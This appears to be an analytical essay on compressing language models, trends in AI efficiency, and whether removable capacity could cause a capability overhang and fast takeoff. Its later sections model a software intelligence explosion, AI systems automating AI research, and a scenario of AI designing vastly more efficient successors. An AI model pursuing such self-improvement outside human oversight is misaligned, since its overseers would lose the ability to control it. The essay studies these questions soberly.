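For memory, they do. A model with half the weights at a quarter of the bits needs an eighth of the space. For speed, each further cut saves less because it leaves other work untouched. Suppose reading weights takes 70% of each step. Going to 4 bits reduces the step to 0.3 + 0.7/4 = 0.475 of its original length, a speed-up of 2.1 times. Halving the number of weights as well brings it to 0.39, or 2.6 times in total. Multiplying the two separate speed-ups would have predicted 3.2. (If the smaller model also has fewer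 layers, the other work shrinks too and the result is better.)

The speedup from combining compression methods also depends on the workload. *Jet-QSparse* (2026) compresses the KV cache, the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps for each conversation, to 4 bits and reads only selected parts of it. With about 252,000 tokens of context and batches of 8 or 16, two Qwen models ran twice as fast as with a 16-bit cache. With an 8-bit cache and no selective reading, they ran almost 1.5 times as fast. At batch size 1, the combination ran at 0.95 to 1.14 times the 16-bit speed, and it brought little benefit with short prompts.

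Combining pruning with quantization may also lower quality further, because both use the same spare capacity. Combining distillation with another method works better, because the extra training repairs some of the damage. The best example is the 4-bit Nemotron 3.5 Super, which Nvidia trained to imitate the original model. It loses almost no quality, but it has as many weights as the original. Von Rad and colleagues didn't quantize their distilled models, so their results can't show how much reasoning ability would survive distillation and quantization together.

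### The net saving today

The estimates below are for chip time per token, relative to an uncompressed model with 16-bit weights and activations at the same batch size.

| Situation | Compression | Net reduction in running cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user at a time | 4-bit weights | 1.4 to 3.6 times, typically about 2 | Little on most tests, up to a fifth of reasoning |
| Busy server | 8-bit weights and activations, or 4-bit experts | 1.3 to 2 times | Usually a few per cent, up to an eighth of reasoning |
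| Busy server | Half-size distilled model, also at 8 bits | 2 to 3 times | Perhaps a third or more of reasoning |

The lower end for a busy server comes from von Rad and colleagues' 8-bit Llama. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* reports 1.68 times for 8-bit arithmetic on a newer chip, in a test that included reading the prompt. The upper end of 2 is a judgement that allows for mixture-of-experts models gaining more from 4-bit weights. The last row multiplies the 1.65 to 1.9 times for a half-size model by the 1.3 to 1.7 times for 8-bit arithmetic, so it is a calculation rather than a measurement. How much ability this combination loses depends heavily on later training, as seen in Nvidia's instruction-tuned Minitron models.

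Saving memory can reduce cost further when limited memory keeps batches small. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits leaves 20 GB free on two 80 GB chips. At 4 bits it leaves 124 GB, enough for six times as many conversations of the same length. On eight chips, free memory rises by only a fifth, from 500 to 604 GB, so a large company that already spreads each model over many chips gains less.

All of these estimates come from models much smaller than the largest in use. Von Rad and colleagues found that larger models generally tolerated compression better, at least up to 70 billion parameters. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) argues that larger models tolerate it worse, and relates the damage to how the rest of the network responds to it. The successful 4-bit releases of models with over a trillion parameters favour the more optimistic view for quantization, but not for pruning.

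Developers of the leading open models already get most of the savings that compression can safely provide. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V4-Pro use 4-bit weights for their experts, as does gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 20.9 billion parameters. Companies with closed models say much less about how they run them, but they have the same incentives and probably use similar methods.

For a model that already has 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the main remaining compression step is 4-bit arithmetic. This would make matrix multiplications about 1.75 times as fast, by SteerQuant's figures. If matrix multiplications take 70% of the running time, the whole model would run about 1.4 times as fast, though it might lose some rare knowledge. Compression without a large loss of ability could therefore cut the cost of running such a model on a busy server by a factor of perhaps 1 to 1.4.

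## Have efficiency gains come in jumps or steadily?

If trained networks held a large reserve of unused capacity that one discovery could release, the resources needed for some ability should at some point have dropped suddenly. Researchers have tracked the model size, running price, hardware and training compute needed for a given ability. All four have fallen quickly, mostly in small steps as developers release new models.

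### The Densing Law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability models have for their size. Capability density is the size a reference model would need to match a given model, divided by that model's actual size. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The researchers estimated it like this:

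1. Train six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on different amounts of text. Measure their loss on correct answers to benchmark questions and fit L = a/P^α + b/D^β, where P is parameters, D is training tokens and the other letters are constants.
2. Use larger finished models to fit a curve that turns this loss into a test score.
3. Take the score of the model in question and work backwards to a loss, then to the size at which a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would reach that loss.
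4. Divide by the model's actual size.

The study measured density in 29 open models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 in 2024. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes a later version with 51 models. In that version, the doubling time was 3.5 months for the period up to April 2025, which is almost an 11-fold increase a year.

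The densities of the record-setting models lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.91). Given this fit and densities that span a factor of 30 or more, a typical model's density is within about a third of the trend value, so a sudden tenfold gain would stand out. The growth rate changed once, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when density measured on the MMLU exam alone began to grow about 50% faster. Xiao, Cai and colleagues attribute this to more investment and more good open models.

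An elevenfold efficiency gain changes the models themselves less than it might sound. By the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, making a model eleven times larger lowers its loss by only about 17%.

Training a model for longer also raises its density, because the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 8B scores 71 on MMLU, while GPT-3 scored 44 with 22 times as many parameters. But by the 6PD rule, Llama took more than twice as much compute to train. The Densing Law is therefore evidence mainly about the memory and compute needed to run a model, not to train it.

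The results also depend on the choice of tests. Xiao, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some developers tune their models for well-known benchmarks, which inflates the scores, and small models can gain the most from this tuning. Li found that knowledge of rare facts hardly follows the law.

### The price of a test score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. Between April 2024 and October 2025, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond and on practice AIME problems fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Across all models, the fall was slower by almost a factor of 2.

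Cheaper chips, thinner profit margins and more efficient models can all lower the price of using a model. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so competition should keep prices near cost. They then divided the total price drop by the drop in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to algorithms. That figure includes gains from quantization and better software for running models, as well as from better models.

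How fast prices fell depended heavily on the GPQA score, from a factor of 1.7 a year for the lowest range of scores to 31 for the highest. Among models scoring 40 to 60%, prices dropped suddenly once. Open-weight models showed no similar drop, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suspect that competition caused it. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found that prices fell unevenly around May 2024 and suggests that cheap open models had pushed down the prices of later closed ones. Prices of openly licensed models fell more slowly and evenly.

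Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found much faster declines. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across six benchmarks and many score levels, prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. These are prices per token and exclude reasoning models, which use many more tokens per answer. Some trends rest on only four models, and the steepest cover a short time because they began after January 2024.

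Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means they fell by factors of only 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Models in each tier also improved over time, which price per token doesn't measure.

### How far small hardware trails the frontier

In 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. The small models took 6 to 12 months to reach the same level.

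| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of benchmarks) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

The lag was longest where people judged the answers, which fits Epoch AI's warning that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks. Better hardware also helped these models keep up, as the largest gaming cards went from 24 to 32 GB of memory, enough for about 40 billion parameters instead of 28 billion.

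That comparison ends in August 2025. A more recent one from Epoch AI covers open-weight models of any size, which have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that this gap is slightly wider than in October 2025. The lag for models that fit on a single card must be at least as long, because they are a subset of all open models, and it is probably much longer. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, is far too large for one card even at 4 bits.

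Open models that run on high-memory laptops have also improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open models that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory in May 2024 and May 2026. The best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates that measure different things.

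The lower figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated how much training compute models needed to reach a given loss on text. That amount fell by a factor of about 20,000 over nine years, or a factor of about 3 each year. The estimate covers pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, but not later training such as reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

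The higher figures come from benchmark scores between 2023 and 2025. For each score, the calculation fits a line through the successive records for the least training compute used to reach it. The compute falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the method of averaging across scores. The factors for individual scores range from about 2 to about 30,000 a year, so the average is very uncertain.

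Two Alibaba models show how such high rates arise. By the 6PD rule, Qwen 2.5 32B took 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven months later, took about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, because it uses only 3 billion parameters per token. It scored 62 on GPQA, compared with 47 for the earlier model. Training compute fell by a factor of 5.5, equivalent to a factor of about 16 a year.

However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so part of the compute saved in training is spent when the model is used. Later models can also learn from the outputs of larger ones, whose training compute isn't counted, and their developers have had more time to tune them for the tests. The higher estimates are therefore a reasonable guide to how soon others can match an existing model with less training compute, but a weaker guide to how much the best models would improve with better methods.

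| What falls | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a given loss on text | 2012–2023 | 3 |
| Training compute for a given benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 16–60 |
| Parameters for a given benchmark score (Densing Law) | 2023–2025 | 11 |
| Price of running a benchmark at a given score | 2024–2025 | 5–10 |
| The same, without hardware and competition | 2024–2025 | 3 |
| Price per token at a given score | 2021–2025 | 9–900, median 50 |

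### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even the estimate of a threefold gain a year may not hold at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reversed the improvements in a small modern language model one at a time to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the individual gains together, including the gain from switching from the older design, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold.

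Experiments could explain an efficiency gain of less than 100-fold at small scale between 2012 and 2023, even with a generous allowance for untested methods. An earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold. A 100-fold gain over eleven years averages only about 1.5-fold a year.

They traced most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which nearly all current language models use. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at an easy target loss to 29 at a harder one. The other was to use less of the compute for larger models and more for longer training. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gain they reconstruct at 2023 scale, measured in logarithms. However, their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters,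 so the 2023 figures extrapolate far beyond their experiments.

If this is right, a steady trend in efficiency doesn't require a steady supply of discoveries. Compared with an LSTM, the transformer looks more efficient every year simply because developers train larger models. Compared with an earlier transformer, there may have been little progress. It also means that people with little compute have gained much less than the headline rates suggest. (A small overtrained model such as Llama 3 8B can still benefit from methods that work only at scale, because its training takes so much compute.)

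Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports similar results from a 165-million-parameter model. Together, three improvements that work at any scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, compared with an estimated factor of 10 to 50 for the transformer at large scale. Some methods are almost useless in small models. Multi-query attention, for instance, saves memory that a small model doesn't need to save.

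### How much of the trend is compression?

Compression seems to account for a small part of the efficiency gains. Xiao, Cai and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models with their originals, and only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density, meaning more ability for its size. The others, including Nvidia's Minitron and Meta's Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, had lost proportionally more ability than size. The researchers think these models may have had too little training after compression. They attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training text. Llama 3 was trained on more than ten times as much text as Llama 1.

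Quantization doesn't affect density, which counts parameters whatever their precision, but it lets small hardware hold much larger models. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit weights throughout its comparison. With about 9 GB set aside for other data, a 32 GB card has room for about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits but only 11 billion at 16 bits. If the Densing Law holds, a model 3.6 times as large is worth about six months of progress, so without quantization the lag might be about a year or more instead of 6 to 12 months. But this gain happened only once, so it doesn't explain why the models that fit on a card kept improving afterwards.

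Compression added to the trend more clearly on the MacBook. The best model it ran in 2026 was a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash with many weights stored at about 2 bits. Going from 4 bits to 2 allowed a model up to twice as large to fit, and there is little room to halve the bits again.

Prices support the same conclusion. A threefold fall each year compounds to a 27-fold fall over three years. Compressing a finished model usually cuts the cost of running it on a busy server by about half at most, unless the developer accepts a large loss of reasoning ability. On a logarithmic scale, halving the cost is about a fifth of the 27-fold fall. The rest has to come from newly trained models and better software. Some of those models learned from larger ones, so distillation in a broad sense could account for a much larger share, but developers rarely publish enough to measure it. Gundlach, Lynch and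 colleagues mention distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible reasons why prices fell fastest for high scores.

### The largest apparent jumps

Sudden drops are easy to find in the price of reaching a given score on a single test. The table shows some of the largest drops in Epoch AI's data, along with the one from DeepSeek-V3. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Score to match | Cheapest before | Cheapest after | Fall |
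|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on MMLU | $20.00 (GPT-3.5, November 2022) | $2.00 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023) | 10× in three months |
| GPT-4 on GPQA | $6.00 (Mistral Large, February 2024) | $0.50 (Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024) | 12× in a week |
| GPT-4o on MATH-500 | $7.50 (GPT-4o, May 2024) | $0.26 (GPT-4o mini, July 2024) | 29× in two months |
| GPT-4o on GPQA | $2.19 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024) | $0.12 (Phi 4, December 2024) | 18× in under three months |
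| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA | $2.19 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024) | $0.48 (DeepSeek-V3, December 2024) | 4.6× in three months |

The lowest price always falls in steps, because it can change only when a company releases a model or cuts a price. The bigger steps were also confined to particular tests. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o on mathematics in July 2024, but no similarly cheap model matched GPT-4o on GPQA until December, when Microsoft's Phi 4 did better. Phi 4 still scored 85 points lower than GPT-4o in LM Arena, which means voters would prefer its answer only about 38% of the time. A general release of unused capacity should have lowered the price of many abilities at once.

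DeepSeek-V3 caused the most excitement, although its price was unremarkable. Epoch AI's fitted trend put the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's GPQA score at $0.41 by that date, slightly below what DeepSeek charged. (With only four models behind it, including V3 itself, that trend is a weak test.)

The drop in its training compute looks more like a jump. Josephson notes that the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that the two runs differed in compute by a factor of 10. If efficiency improves threefold a year, five months should bring a factor of only 1.6.

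GPT-4 is a better baseline for DeepSeek-V3 than Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that used far more compute than its ability required. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, over six times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ that the 6PD rule gives for DeepSeek-V3 (37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens). DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and efficiency growing 3 times a year would improve by a factor of about 7 in that time. V3 was also much better than GPT-4, scoring 57% on GPQA against 33%, so the real gain was larger than the difference in compute. DeepSeek was therefore on the trend or somewhat ahead of it. It used a mixture-of-experts design, a more compact form of attention and low-precision training, none of which removes weights from an existing model.

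R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, didn't start a series of sudden gains either. The next table shows some of the best open models trained with similar amounts of compute, scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, updated | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
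| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek gained about 4 points in six months with hardly any more training compute. The uncertainty on each score is larger than most of these differences, but there is no sign of a leap. BestHub's *Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus* reports that Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, matched Llama 4 Maverick, from the year before, with less than a tenth of the training compute. A factor of 10 in a year is well within the range of existing estimates for benchmark scores.

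The transformer is the best candidate for a jump in training efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that it improved efficiency by a factor of 7, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate a factor of about 77 at 2017 levels of compute. But if the transformer's advantage grows with scale, developers could get most of the gain only gradually, as they built larger models.

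Reasoning models brought the clearest jump in ability. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on the capabilities index in September 2024, 7 points above the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released two months later. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year, so the gap was more than a year's progress. Epoch AI found that the best score then rose by 14 points a year. Reasoning models do better partly by writing many more tokens for each answer, so these gains didn't lower running costs.

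## Does removable capacity imply a capability overhang and a faster takeoff?

AI has mostly become more efficient in small steps so far, but a jump could still come when AI first matches people at some important kind of work. In *Neural Net Sparsity*, the introduction to the bibliography of compressed networks mentioned earlier, Gwern writes that once any network reaches a goal, a much more efficient one can probably follow, perhaps orders of magnitude smaller or faster. The older idea of hardware overhang is that the world may already have far more computing power than the first advanced AI needs, so people could run many copies of it at once.

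Together, the two ideas give this argument:

1. A network learns to do some important work, such as AI research, as well as people do.
2. Engineers can soon make a version that does the same work at a fraction of the cost.
3. The developer has not already made that saving when the network first appears.
4. Existing hardware can run the extra copies.
5. The extra copies improve AI faster, and each improvement helps them find the next.

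If all five hold, takeoff could be fast. The argument also assumes that the small network is hard to train directly, since otherwise there would be no large network to shrink.

### Three things people call overhang

| What is in reserve | How people release it | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spare hardware | Write software that can use it, or train a larger model | Many copies, or a more capable model |
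| Abilities that users haven't yet brought out | Better prompts, tools or fine-tuning | More ability from the same weights |
| Compressible models | Pruning, quantization or distillation | The same ability for less memory or computation |

Chess gives an example of spare hardware. A desktop computer from 1994 could probably have beaten the world champion with today's chess programs, but nobody had written them yet. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 using special chips.

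AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" in a related sense, for how far leading labs could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly with larger training runs. A reader commented that many people instead mean the hardware for running models. The reader wrote that GPT-4 probably trained on about 10,000 chips and can run on about 8. On those figures, the chips that trained it could run about 1,250 copies.

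Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite an analysis in which a single improvement to prompts or tools often raised performance on particular tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. These gains don't require a smaller network, so they aren't evidence that any weights are surplus. Pruning results also don't show whether any chips are idle.

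### Can a much cheaper version follow soon?

People argued about this in 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known large model. The case against a sudden takeoff started from GPT-3's price of 6 cents for 750 words. If price rose in proportion to size, the same text from a model a thousand times larger would cost $60, about what a good human writer charges. Transforming the economy might also take more copies of the model than the roughly 8 billion people alive, and companies would first have to build the computers to run them.

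Critics answered that engineers can distil, prune and otherwise compress large models, and that the most reliable way to get a small, fast model is to train a big, slow one first. The original author replied that distillation loses much of the gain. When Google distilled its Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, into a model a fifth of the size, the smaller model lost most of the large model's improvement. The critics pointed out that a distilled model with 1% of the weights still kept about a third of the improvement.

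In that last result, the student networks were dense, so discarding 99% of the weights saved a lot of memory but not much computation.

The price was also a poor measure of what it cost to run the network. By the 2P rule, GPT-3 needs 350 billion FLOP per token, or 3.5 × 10¹⁴ for 750 words (about 1,000 tokens). If hardware that performs 100 trillion operations a second rents for a dollar an hour, processing those words takes 3.5 seconds and costs a tenth of a cent. The price could therefore fall about sixtyfold without any change to the network, as long as the chips were in constant use.

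Both sides were partly right. The price of a given ability has fallen quickly, but mostly because of newly trained models, better software and cheaper hardware, while distilled models half the original size have lost much of their reasoning ability. Gwern's claim therefore holds up well if the more efficient network can be a new one that arrives a year or two later. If it has to be made from the finished network within weeks, the evidence supports about a twofold saving on a busy server, and only if the model hasn't already been compressed.

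Developers also usually make that saving themselves. DeepSeek presented the smaller models distilled from R1 in the same paper as R1, and the leading open models are now released with 4-bit weights, so the remaining saving is perhaps a factor of 1 to 1.4.

Capability lost in compression matters more for AI research than for ordinary use, because the first model that can do this research as well as people may only just manage it. A compressed copy that had lost a third of its reasoning ability would cost less to run, but it could no longer do the work.

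### Is there enough hardware to run the copies?

There probably is, even without compression. Suppose a company trains a model in T seconds. Its chips then perform 6PD/T FLOP per second, and a copy that produces v tokens per second needs 2Pv. Dividing one by the other gives the number of copies that the same chips can run:

copies = 3D/(Tv).

The size of the model cancels out. With 15.6 trillion training tokens, as for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, 90 days of training and 10 tokens per second per copy, the result is about 600,000 copies. This is optimistic, because chips usually do less arithmetic per second when running a model than when training one. But it agrees with Eth and Davidson's 2025 estimate that the computing power needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expected many millions within a few years, because developers train larger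 models on more text.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also points out that the end of training frees a large amount of hardware to run fast-thinking AIs. This supports the hardware half of the argument but makes removable capacity less important. In the example, a 1.4-fold saving raises the number of copies from 600,000 to 840,000, but 600,000 could run without any saving.

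The number of copies can be a misleading measure of how much work they do. Eth and Davidson note that the first systems able to do all AI research might have to reason for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. If the ratio were 3,000 to 1, the 600,000 copies would do the work of 200 experts. A fourfold saving would then add the work of another 600, which a company would certainly notice.

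### What can a saving buy?

Compression adds no ability by itself, since at best the compressed model does everything the original did. To get more out of AI, the developer has to use the resources that compression frees.

More copies help with work that can be divided, but research is hard to divide beyond a point because copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that a hundred times as many AI researchers produce ten times as much research. By that rule, four times as many copies produce twice as much research.

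Longer reasoning helps when more attempts raise the chance of success. If a model solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts and a program can check the answers, it has a 59% chance of solving the problem within four attempts (1 − 0.8⁴). More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

Of these options, only using a larger model changes the network itself. A developer that can compress its models fourfold can run one with four times as many parameters on the same hardware. By the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, this lowers the loss by about 10%. But the developer first has to train the larger model, which takes four times the compute on the same text, and the larger model may not compress as well as the smaller one did.

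### A fourfold saving on fixed hardware

If a company running 100,000 copies of a model cuts the cost of running each one to a quarter, it can run 400,000 copies on the same chips. This gain happens once, and its importance depends on how fast costs were already falling. If costs fall by a factor of g each year, a one-time cut by a factor of s equals 12 × ln s / ln g months of progress.

| Net saving | If costs fall 10-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
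|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 2 times | 4 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 4 times | 7 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 17 months | 25 months |

The fourfold saving equals 7 to 10 months of the price trend of 5 to 10 times a year. The 3-fold column counts only better algorithms and software, so it is a fairer comparison for a company whose chips stay the same. Fourfold is generous in either case, since the 1.4 in the first row is the top of the range for the open models that now lead the field.

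The saving quadruples the number of copies but doesn't change their yearly growth rate. With efficiency tripling each year, the company would have gone from 100,000 copies to 300,000 after one year and 900,000 after two. With the saving, it has 400,000, then 1.2 million, then 3.6 million.

The same is true if every later model can also be compressed fourfold. Compression would add to growth only if the factor kept rising, say to eight next year and sixteen the year after. Quantization leaves little room for that, because the number of bits in a 4-bit weight can be halved only twice before it reaches one.

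### When AI systems do the research

The company's growth rate stayed the same because people were still making the improvements. If AI systems make the improvements, extra copies also mean extra research. Eth and Davidson use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware while AI systems do all the research.

They explain it with a toy model. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AIs. The next doubling needs more papers, because researchers find the easy improvements first, but two AIs now write them. In one version the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, and in the other it rises by half. The last two rows of the table add a fourfold compression saving, so four AIs begin the work instead of one.

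| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers needed triple | 2 months | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Papers needed rise by half | 2 months | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Triple, with fourfold saving | 0.5 months | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Rise by half, with fourfold saving | 0.5 months | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, progress fizzles, with each doubling taking 50% longer than the one before. If it needs only 50% more papers, each doubling takes 25% less time, and all the doublings together take only 8 months. Taken literally, that means infinite progress within 8 months. In reality progress would slow at some point, if only because of physical limits, and Eth and Davidson don't know how far off those limits are.

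The fourfold saving makes every doubling four times as fast, but it can't turn the fizzle into an explosion. In the fizzle, the fifth doubling still takes 2.5 months, longer than the first took without the saving. In the explosion, the fourfold saving brings the end forward from 8 months to 2, while a 1.4-fold saving would bring it forward to 5.7 months. Removable capacity could therefore make an explosion arrive sooner, but something else has to cause it.

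Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson describe the feedback with a single number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. (A doubling of quality means any improvement worth as much to AI research as running twice as many copies.) Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1 they all take the same time. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next ones take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. That is still about a 30-fold improvement in a little under a year, so even a fizzle could be fast for a while. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

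### Is r above 1?

Epoch AI's central estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjust upward for better prompts and tools and for entirely new abilities, and guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4.

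But Epoch AI's estimates come from years when researchers had more computing power to test their ideas each year. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that r could be much lower on fixed hardware, and experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give some idea of how much lower. Without the methods that help only as models grow, efficiency improved by at most about 1.5 times a year instead of 3. On a logarithmic scale, 1.5 is 37% of 3. Reducing the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 in the same proportion gives about 0.5, which would clearly be a fizzle. This correction is crude because it applies a result about language models to image classifiers.

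Eth and Davidson have several answers. As software improves, each experiment takes less computation, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They could also check every experiment for mistakes before running it. These answers are reasonable, but small experiments are most likely to miss the methods that help only at large scale.

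Crowding can also prevent the explosion in the toy model. If four times as many copies do only twice as much research, each doubling of the number of AIs produces 1.4 times as many papers, but the next step requires 1.5 times as many. Eth and Davidson leave this effect out of their graphs and expect it to be weaker for AI systems than for people, because copies can share memories and coordinate more easily. Estimates of r based on the number of human researchers already include some crowding, so subtracting the full effect from them would count some of it twice.

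Another obstacle is that each new generation of AI may take months to train. Compression largely avoids this delay. Quantizing Llama 3.1 8B, for example, took 10 minutes. Early in a takeoff, AI systems might therefore start with the remaining compression savings, because they are the quickest to achieve. Those savings would soon run out, and further progress would again depend on training new models.

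### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Google DeepMind has published the most direct evidence on this question. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

According to figures from that report in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people. In an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive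 AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

Both positions can be true. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time between an idea and a finished model. If AI did all of it instantly, the whole process would be only 1.4 times as fast. AI could therefore be a major factor in some of the lab's gains without speeding up research as a whole by much.

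The interview also gives other reasons for the gains. *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* ("DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves"; Morris, 2026), the Arabic version of the Financial Times article, quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that nothing big had suddenly changed, and that investments the lab had chosen six or seven months earlier had produced results one by one. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also plans to spend about $205 billion on AI this year, so its hardware is not fixed. Kavukcuoglu also has a commercial reason to talk up the lab's progress. The October finding is better evidence about the overall pace, although it is now two months old and AI's share of the work has been rising quickly.

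None of this shows that r is above 1. Estimating r would require Google DeepMind to report how much its software improved for each increase in research effort, apart from the effect of new hardware. Its reports so far are consistent with a lab where AI helps a great deal but people still limit the speed of research.

### When a jump is still plausible

A new compression method could spread very quickly. If someone published a program that halved the computation finished models need on companies' existing chips, without harming the models' reasoning, companies could install it within weeks, and the world's AI systems could do twice as much work. The method would have to work on models that are already at 4 bits. It also couldn't depend on skipping scattered zeros, because that would require new chips, and companies take years to replace their chips. No known method meets these conditions,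 but large teams of AI agents may search for one much faster than people have.

A jump is also possible if a lab starts using a new model internally before compressing it. On a busy server, compression would usually give at most about a twofold saving, equivalent to less than eight months of progress.

If Anyone Builds It describes a larger jump, in which an AI that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power to run might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand smarter AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. The supplement argues that there is plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. Eth and Davidson similarly point out that a human brain may perform about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, while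 the largest AI models of early 2025 took close to 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

These comparisons suggest that far more efficient thinking machines are possible, but they don't show that a trained network like GPT-4 can be compressed to match a brain's efficiency. Nobody has come close to that efficiency by deleting or rounding a trained network's weights. If AI systems reach it, they will probably do so through new designs and training, and whether they get there quickly depends on r.

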